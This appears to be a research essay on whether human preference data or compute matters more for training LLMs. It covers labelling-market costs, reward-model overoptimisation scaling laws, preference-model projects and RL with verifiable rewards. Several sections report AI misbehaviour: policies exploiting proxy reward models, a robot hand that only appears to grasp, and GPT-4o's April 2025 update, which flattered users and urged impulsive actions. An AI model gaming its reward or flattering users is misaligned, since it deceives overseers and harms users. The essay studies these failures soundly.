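In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang compared the estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies (Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox) with the cost of the computation used to train leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The companies' combined revenue was about 3.1 times the total cost of the computation.

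The revenue total includes everything customers bought that year, for any model or experiment, while the computation total includes only final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. The figures come from investor documents that included projections for the end of the year. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion, and found shares of 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. If these shares are typical, counting all research computation reduces Zhu and Kang's ratio from 3.1 to between 0.3 and 0.7.

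One of their case studies has the same weakness. MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 examples, using $500,000 of computation for reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang assume that human labelling would have cost $100 per example, or $14 million in total, which is 28 times the cost of the computation. This cost is hypothetical, and MiniMax may have got many examples from other models instead. Even if it had paid $14 million, that would have been only about a tenth of the $141 million it spent on research computation over a year.

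Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't be the growth of total spending. Scale AI alone earned about $870 million in 2024, so 88-fold growth would mean the whole industry earned not much more than $10 million in 2023. Lambert estimates that the preference labels for Llama 2 alone cost $8 million. Zhu and Kang say that the figure is largely due to Mercor, which was very small at the time, and that they don't expect such growth to continue.

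Depue estimates, without explaining how, that AI developers now spend roughly $7 billion a year with data vendors, excluding in-house work. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $725 billion that year. Depue's figure is about 1 per cent of that.

That percentage makes human data look smaller than it is. The $725 billion pays for buildings and chips that will last for years, and much of their capacity will serve cloud customers and people using finished models. It leaves out other companies' investment, while the $7 billion leaves out developers' own staff and the text that nobody paid for. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computation in 2026, which is closer to an annual running cost. But that figure still includes serving users,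 and OpenAI is only one of the vendors' many customers.

| Spending on human data | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling companies' 2024 revenue | Final training runs of leading 2024 models | 310% |
| The same | Those developers' research computation, if final runs are 9.6–22.6% of it | 30–70% |
| Depue's $7 billion a year | OpenAI's computation in 2026 | 14% |
| The same | Four companies' planned investment in 2026 | 1% |

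If all other AI developers together spend as much on computation as OpenAI does, the 14 per cent falls to 7 per cent. Barber and Denain report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. They still expect spending on computation to be far larger, since OpenAI's research computation alone is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. Spending on human data is therefore small compared with total spending on computation, though it may exceed the cost of the final run that produces a particular model.

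### Mercor's revenue and the vendors' interests

Mercor recruits professionals to train and test AI models. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, the company had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products.

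The $2 billion that Mercor announced in the summer is a run rate, meaning June's revenue multiplied by 12. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, put the run rate at $3 billion by the end of October.

All these figures are gross revenue, the total customers pay, which is the right measure of what developers spend. Contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of it, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Experts therefore received roughly $400 million for the half-year.

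Many of the people who say that AI needs more experts make money from supplying them. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (November 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. In the same piece, he announced $750 million of new investment at a $20 billion valuation. Labelbox, one of the vendors in Zhu and Kang's total, sponsored Patel's interview with Sutton. Barber and Denain's interviewees included founders of reinforcement-learning environment companies.

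These interests are a reason to discount forecasts more heavily than records of actual spending. Depue, for example, expects annual spending on data to pass $100 billion by 2030 and argues that tenfold growth is reasonable, but tenfold growth from $7 billion would bring spending to only $70 billion. Reaching $100 billion would require spending to almost double every year for four years.

### What the money buys

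Depue says the market is moving from unskilled labelling towards specialised workflows, working environments and evaluations. According to Barber and Denain, Scale's rivals Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mostly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. An environment is software in which the policy can act, such as a copy of a travel website. A task combines an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, with a way of grading the result.

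SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack. One such environment may support hundreds of tasks.

| What developers buy | Example | What people mainly contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Which of two replies is better | Judgment |
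| Expert solutions | A lawyer's draft of a securities filing | Knowledge of how to do the work |
| Rubrics | Criteria for grading the filing | Judgment, and knowledge of what matters |
| Tasks with automatic graders | A software bug and tests for the repair | A goal and a way to check it |
| Simulated workplaces | A working copy of a spreadsheet program | A place to practise |

Data companies still sell people's judgments of model output. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) describes Mercor's lawyers, doctors and writers as evaluating models' answers, and says that some researchers expect simulated environments to replace human feedback in some areas. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds such environments. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive had already invested in the company. Depue's $7 billion figure isn't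 broken down by product, so it can't be used to work out how much developers spend on human judgment.

The bitter lesson applies most directly to expert solutions, which show the policy how people do the work. AlphaGo learned from human games in this way, but AlphaGo Zero learned without them. The lesson also applies to comparisons and rubrics to the extent that they contain experts' predictions. It is a weak argument against tasks and simulated workplaces, which correspond to the rules and board that DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero.

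Office work has thousands of goals and no rulebook, unlike Go, where one set of rules was enough for millions of games. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Closing the loopholes in a task's grading also takes many rounds of revision. Sutton's preferred alternative, an agent that keeps learning while it is in use, would find its tasks in the real workplace, so nobody would have to build a copy of it. But the agent would make its early mistakes on real customers, which is one of Rogers's objections.

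### Why spending on experts keeps rising

Spending on human data has grown since 2024. If it had already been $7 billion that year, Depue's figure, vendors other than Scale AI would have needed more than $6 billion of revenue. Sacra puts Mercor's run rate at the end of 2024 at only $34.6 million. Mercor has since grown faster than the market, because it and its competitors took over work that Scale lost. But Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*, wrote in May that Mercor was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors. By July, Outlook Business reported more than $4 million a day.

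One reason for developers to keep buying tasks is that tasks, like prompts with rubrics, become less useful as the policy masters them. A task that the policy always fails is also useless, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a starting success rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent. One suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70 per cent. Harder replacement tasks are likely to take experts longer to write. If each task supports 64 attempts on each of five passes, as Erdil and colleagues assume, developers need one new task for every 320 rollouts. The number of tasks needed then grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, so the exponent g in the earlier cost formula is 1.

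This growth could slow because developers can reuse a copied website across many training runs, vendors charge a quarter to a fifth as much for tasks they can also sell to other developers, and models may learn to write good tasks themselves.

Rising spending also doesn't prove that computation needs experts, because Sutton would expect developers to buy human knowledge for as long as it helps. He told Patel that putting more human knowledge into language models makes them better, "so it feels good", and that the approaches that lose out in the bitter lesson usually start this way. A better test would hold the human input constant, keep adding computation, and measure when the model stops improving.

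## How far a reward model built on human preferences can be optimised

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on a fixed set of labels, optimised against them harder and harder, and measured when the answers stopped improving.

Paying people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead, and treated its scores as the standard of quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

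They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the starting policy generates n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n does not train the policy, and a larger n means stronger optimisation against the proxy.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers, but when given 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air. The proxy scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while the gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Single prompts are noisy, but the averages over many prompts followed a regular pattern.

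### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The starting policy scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Roughly, a determines how quickly the score rises at first, and b determines how much overoptimisation lowers it.

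Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the score is b × exp(a/b − 1).

The paper shows its constants only in plots, so the example below uses invented ones: a = 0.6 for both methods, b = 0.1 for best-of-n, and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

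| Method | d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of about 6 answers | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Best of about 150 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Best of about 22,000 (peak) | 3 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| The same, at its peak | 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| The same, further on | 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| The same, further still | 20 | 403 | 0 |

Going from 150 answers to 22,000 takes about 150 times as much computation and adds 0.10 to the score. Past the peak, more computation makes the answers worse, and at d = 20 the trained policy is no better than the one it started from. This decline doesn't show in the proxy's own score, which kept rising roughly in line with d in the experiments.

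Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same problem in direct preference methods, which have no separate reward model, and reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits them, with GPT-4's verdicts as the standard. A peak of this kind would explain Karpathy's remark that developers cannot run RLHF for very long, and DeepSeek's decision to limit the number of training steps that used preference rewards.

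### Larger reward models and more labels

Developers can move the peak by using more computation on the reward model. With the labels held at 90,000, larger proxies had about the same a in reinforcement learning but a steadily smaller b. The peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so a small change in b moves it a long way. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20 and doubles its height to 3.0. This supports the claim that a given number of labels achieves more as machine learning improves.

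The amount of labelled data also matters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tested whether more computation could make up for missing labels. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684 without changing the gold score. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655.

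They could not find a neat formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Leaving out a factor for how many of the labelled answers are relevant to a given prompt, the best possible improvement is roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log L)),

where σ is the spread in quality among the starting policy's answers, K is the allowed KL divergence and L is the number of labels. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a random group. The tallest of 1,000 people is taller than the tallest of 100, but each tenfold increase in the group adds less height than the one before.

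If K is large enough not to matter, the formula gives 3.7σ for 1,000 labels and 5.3σ for a million. Doubling 3.7σ to 7.4σ would take a trillion labels.

The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log L) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak scores, and one based on log L explained 99.0 per cent. A curve based on √L explained 80 per cent, and a straight line 57 per cent. The two logarithmic curves therefore fit almost equally well, and both imply steeply diminishing returns.

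The "min" in the formula means that, with a fixed stock of labels, further optimisation gains nothing once K exceeds log L. For best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so the largest useful n grows at most in proportion to L. To make good use of ten times as many candidate answers, a developer therefore needs at least about ten times as many labels. In the earlier cost formula for preference data, this means an exponent g of at least 1. This result holds only in an idealised model where all the labels are collected in advance. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies, and they list both as future work.

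Some of the shortfall in reinforcement learning has nothing to do with labels. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out the most that any method could gain for a given KL divergence when the reward is correct. If β is the price of KL divergence in training, the gain is

β × [KL(trained, starting) + KL(starting, trained)],

where the two terms measure the divergence in opposite directions. The researchers present this as disproving the older rule that reward grows with the square root of KL. The two agree when rewards follow a normal distribution, though. Ideal training then raises the average reward by σ²/β, and each KL term is σ²/(2β²), which makes the gain σ√(2K).

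In experiments on safety and summarisation by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n came close to the limit, while two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. Better algorithms could therefore get more out of the same reward model. But they also show that the loss from using an imperfect proxy grows with the proxy's errors and as β falls, so optimising harder increases the loss from the same errors. Averaging several reward models helps, and under their assumptions the result approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√m for m models, so a hundred models would cut the remaining error to about a tenth. Averaging should help much less with a mistake that every model learned from the same raters.

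### What a synthetic gold standard cannot show

The gold model's labels are correct by definition, but human raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks like what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Their curves measure how badly a proxy copies the labels, but they don't measure any gap between the labels and what people intended. If raters share a mistake, the real peak is probably lower than the measured one.

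The riddle whose answer is a sponge shows that the gold model also made mistakes. The proxy chose one of 30,000 answers, a sentence calling a pothole a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the sponge, though a person who knew the riddle would probably disagree.

The gold model and the proxies also all used the GPT-3 architecture, so any mistakes they shared would make the proxies look more reliable than they would if tested against human judges. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that can. Models have become far more capable since 2022, so this warning matters more now.

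### Returns in larger training runs

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) studied more realistic training, with policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. They trained more than 20 models on a mixture of conversation, mathematics and code.

Sampling more answers per prompt during training helped at first. A nine-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge before PPO training. After PPO with a nine-billion-parameter reward model, it averaged 52.3 with four answers per prompt and 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the averages were 53.5 and 53.6, so the extra answers added only 0.1 points.

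As the policy trained on more than 200,000 prompts, its reward rose steadily, but its results on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent made the policy noticeably worse, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

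Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, training improved the smallest policy's reasoning results by 4.4 per cent and the largest's by 1.9 per cent. The largest policy may have had less room to improve. Gao and colleagues had compared two much smaller policies and also found that the larger one gained less, though both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Even so, the pattern is some evidence against the view that preference training becomes more valuable as models grow.

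More *labels* did help: on a set of 11,000 mathematics questions, the reward model got better at picking correct answers almost linearly as the number of different questions grew. Adding questions worked better than adding solutions to the same questions. The DeepMind paper on efficient exploration cites Hou and colleagues as finding little gain from extra preference data, but the plateau they found came from extra prompts and rollouts.

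For mathematics and code, the study's labels recorded whether an answer was correct rather than human preferences, so raters' tastes cannot explain the plateau in those subjects. Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the learned reward model or weaknesses in the training algorithm. On a test of general conversation, using 16 answers per prompt caused a significant drop in performance, and the policy trained with the smaller reward model did better than the one trained with the larger. They suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference labels.

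### Preference models that improve with scale

Three projects in 2025 tried to build much better reward models without paying for many more labels. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took human judgments from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other preference data.

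| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a factual error or a polished answer that misses the point | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Objective | Picking the correct solution in mathematics or code | Improvement on all tests for the 72-billion model, mixed results for the 7-billion model, none for the smallest |
| Subjective | Predicting which answer users or expert raters prefer | No improvement, and sometimes a decline |

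The adversarial results are the most encouraging for RLHF, because a policy that exploits a reward model often does so with polished but faulty answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may be vulnerable to such answers because they were trained on too little data. The objective results are less useful than they look, since a program can often check mathematics and code without preference data. More data did not help on subjective questions, where there is no obvious substitute for asking people.

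Style is part of the explanation, because the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while users in some of the tests tended to choose longer answers. After a correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted preferences better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but extra training data still brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues leave the reason open, but StackExchange voters and chatbot users may want different things, in which case more StackExchange votes would not help.

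The forum data did reduce the need for other labels. Fine-tuned on about 7,000 ordinary preference labels, the 72-billion-parameter model chose the better piece of code 60.8 per cent of the time without the forum training and 69.3 per cent with it. Fine-tuning on 800,000 labels from another dataset, without the forum training, gave 72.2 per cent. The free forum votes therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between the small and large label sets. For predicting chatbot users' preferences, the corresponding figures were 64.8, 66.7 and 68.1 per cent, so the votes closed a little more than half of the gap.

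The second project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), combined human and model labelling. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, many with unreliable labels. Human annotators checked a small set, using search engines and other tools but making the final decisions themselves. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in the larger pool. Language models then relabelled those similar pairs, using the human-checked examples as a guide. This stage produced about a million pairs. The system then filtered and relabelled the rest without people.

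A reward model of only 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the 26 million pairs that were kept, averaged 75.2 across seven tests. The best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An 8-billion-parameter version of the new model averaged 79.3. People mainly did careful checks aimed at the reward model's mistakes, which seems a much better use of raters' time than labelling pairs at random. But people had also supplied some of the original labels, so the number of pairs checked for the project understates the human input.

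Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, went further by removing human labels from most of the training. Their method, POLAR, shows a reward model three answers to a prompt, two from one language model and the third from another. The reward model learns to give a higher score to the pair from the same language model. Developers can generate such examples without limit. A second stage uses human rankings to teach the reward model which differences people care about.

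POLAR scores an answer by how closely it resembles a reference answer. In creative writing, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the preferred answer 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.9 per cent for the earlier reward models. It also beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model by 5.8 percentage points on average. Training with it as the reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on 20 tests from 47.4 to 56.3 per cent. Dou and colleagues found that POLAR's performance improved predictably with more computation.

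POLAR comes closest to what Sutton recommends, a general method that uses more computation to produce a better judge. But the reference answers have to come from people or from a strong model, so some of the improvement may reflect the extra information in those answers. Rewarding a policy for resembling an answer also does little to push it beyond that answer, so Silver and Sutton's objection about ceilings would apply fully to POLAR.

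All three projects show that computation and cheap data can make a reward model more accurate for the same number of purchased labels. In most of their tests, the reward model chooses between existing answers. Gao and colleagues instead studied what happens when a policy searches for answers that the reward model overrates. Greater accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that a policy can be optimised much further before its answers get worse.

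### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which it had plenty of human approval, but that approval was misleading. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

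The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

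The problem was not a shortage of ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them had rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 ratings in that time, and in less than three weeks it would have matched the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

Checks before the release did not stop it. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but their instructions covered tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Users liked the new version, which persuaded the company to release it.

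A synthetic gold standard leaves out this gap. If thumbs-up had been the gold score, the update would have looked like progress, because users did approve of the answers when they read them. People found the fault only when they judged the model's behaviour more broadly. The episode also doesn't fit neatly into a choice between human judgment and measured consequences. A thumbs-up is a real reaction from the user, but a user who approves of advice about leaving a job is still predicting how it will turn out.

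The episode also bears on Silver and Sutton's proposal to let users' satisfaction adjust the reward, though OpenAI used quick reactions to single answers, not reports from people who had experienced the results over time. The more a satisfaction signal resembles a thumbs-up, the more it will reward flattery. OpenAI's planned remedies included changing its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer it explicitly away from sycophancy. The company's judgment about good behaviour would therefore override part of what users had rewarded.

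OpenAI has not published measurements of how much of the change came from the thumbs data rather than other parts of the update. The episode is good evidence that abundant approval can mislead a developer, but it is little evidence of how far a carefully built reward model can be optimised.

### What fresh labels repair

The curves in the 2022 experiments assume that the reward model stays the same while the policy changes. Developers can instead stop partway, collect labels on the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might achieve if a and b stayed the same in every round and the distances d added up. With k rounds of equal length, the gold score becomes

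R(d) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k).

In the invented example, a single run peaked at d = 7.4 with a score of 1.48. Collecting new labels halfway, at d = 3.7, would raise the score at d = 7.4 to 2.50. The new peak would be at twice the distance and have twice the score. In general, k rounds multiply both by k.

If each round needs the same number of labels, the achievable improvement grows in proportion to the total number of labels. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula for labels collected in advance, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. The proportional result is surely too optimistic, and Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some number of rounds. But the DeepMind experiment on efficient exploration also suggests that collecting labels in rounds helps, since part of its tenfold saving came from labelling the current policy's answers.

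Fresh labels correct the errors that appear when a policy produces answers unlike those its reward model was trained on, provided raters can recognise any trick the policy has learned. On Gao and colleagues' analysis, fresh labels do not affect the losses already included in a, such as those from random noise in the reward model.

This makes it hard to describe preference data as a fixed cost. In the 2022 experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If a developer collects a new batch each time the policy has moved a set distance, a run that is ten times as long needs ten times as many batches. The exponent g is then 1 again, though a better reward model can reduce the data needed in each batch or let the policy move further between batches.

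Fresh labels don't help when raters like the behaviour that needs correcting. OpenAI had a constant supply of new feedback from a product that hundreds of millions of people use every week, but it could have retrained its reward model on new thumbs-up data every day without learning that the flattery was a fault.

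## What training on automatically checked rewards has and has not achieved

Flattery would not have raised GPT-4o's score on a maths problem with a known answer, because a program can score the model's answer just by comparing it with the correct one. This check also takes very little compute. Training on such verifiable rewards is close to what the bitter-lesson argument recommends, and by 2025 developers had done enough of it to see where it works.

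### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Suppose a policy is trained on the question "How many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 11?", whose answer is 130. The policy writes 16 solutions, each with its reasoning and a final number in a set format, so that a program can find the number and compare it with 130. Four attempts are right, and most of the others give 142, which is the count with multiples of 11 still included. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final number is correct and 0 otherwise.

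As in the rubric example, DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to each attempt's advantage.

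| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A successful attempt is reinforced most strongly when it is the only success. Developers discard problems that the policy always or never solves because those problems provide no training signal. People supply the problem and its answer, but nobody shows the policy how to reason. The program checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 130 through two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one.

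### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek trained a large base model this way without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover, a worry much like Silver and Sutton's.

Training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor's score. The model's solutions grew steadily longer during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward depended only on the response's format and whether the answer was correct.

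The supplement to a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the run took 101,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour), or about $202,000 at rental prices. The model made about 5.3 million attempts, 512 in each of 10,400 training steps. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label costs 67 cents, and at that price, having people check every attempt would have cost $3.6 million. Their estimate was for reading about 300 words, while these solutions could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

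DeepSeek did not run the same training with a preference-based reward model. The closest comparison is DeepSeek-V3, which the company had trained from the same base model using demonstrations and an earlier reward pipeline. It scored 39.2 per cent on the same contest, but the two models differ in too many ways for the gap between their scores to measure the effect of the reward alone. Guo and colleagues say they kept learned reward models away from reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would have taken a lot of computation.

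R1-Zero relied more on human examples than AlphaGo Zero did. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek credits this pretraining with giving the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among. The reinforcement learning problems were also limited to those a program could mark. The team's 26,000 maths questions include no proofs, because it is hard to tell whether a proof written in ordinary language is correct.

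Some checkable tasks benefited less than others. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, DeepSeek-V3 was rated 1,134 and the finished R1 model 2,029. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software, the share of problems solved rose only from 42.0 to 49.2 per cent. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because software tests take a long time to run.

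### More computation on the same problems

Sutton expects methods of this kind to keep improving as computation grows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this in unusually long experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They kept the human input fixed at about 53,000 maths problems with known answers as training continued, and set aside 1,000 of those problems to measure progress. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters.

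They found that the pass rate R after C hours of computation followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation that produces half of the total gain, and B the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run, leaving out the earliest part, gave a ceiling of 0.645. The researchers then trained for another 50,000 hours, and the pass rate levelled off at about 0.65. The fitted B was 1.7, which implies the following returns.

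| Computation, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total possible gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 99.96% |

The first tenfold increase in computation beyond C_mid brings almost all the remaining improvement, and the second brings less than 2 per cent of the gain. So with the same model and the same problems, further training eventually stops helping even when the rewards are accurate. In the stable runs here, extra computation did no harm, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models the true score eventually fell. But the researchers measured progress with the same kind of answer-matching that supplied the reward, so a policy that reached right answers by bad reasoning would have scored just as well.

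The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same early data, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 per cent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted its own training runs with both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the observed range well. It is hard to predict a plateau from a short run, and few groups can afford long runs.

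Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling in several ways. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher pass rate, and larger batches of problems had a similar effect. In one early version of the recipe, calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. None of these changes needed more human work. Some methods that looked better with little computation were worse with a lot, which the researchers present as a case of the bitter lesson.

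All this favours Sutton, but it leaves a large gap because the study did not vary the number of problems and left the effect of training data to future work. If new problems raise the performance ceiling much more than extra attempts at old ones do, the experts who write new problems remain as important as the vendors of training tasks claim.

### New abilities or better odds

AlphaGo Zero found strategies that no human had taught it. Researchers disagree about whether language models do the same under this kind of training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

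An example with two problems shows why the number matters. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises its success on A to 80 per cent, but the model stops trying the approach that occasionally worked on B.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 attempt | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Trained, 1 attempt | 80% | 0% | 40% |
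| Base, 128 attempts | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Trained, 128 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' successful solutions. Six training algorithms performed about equally. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

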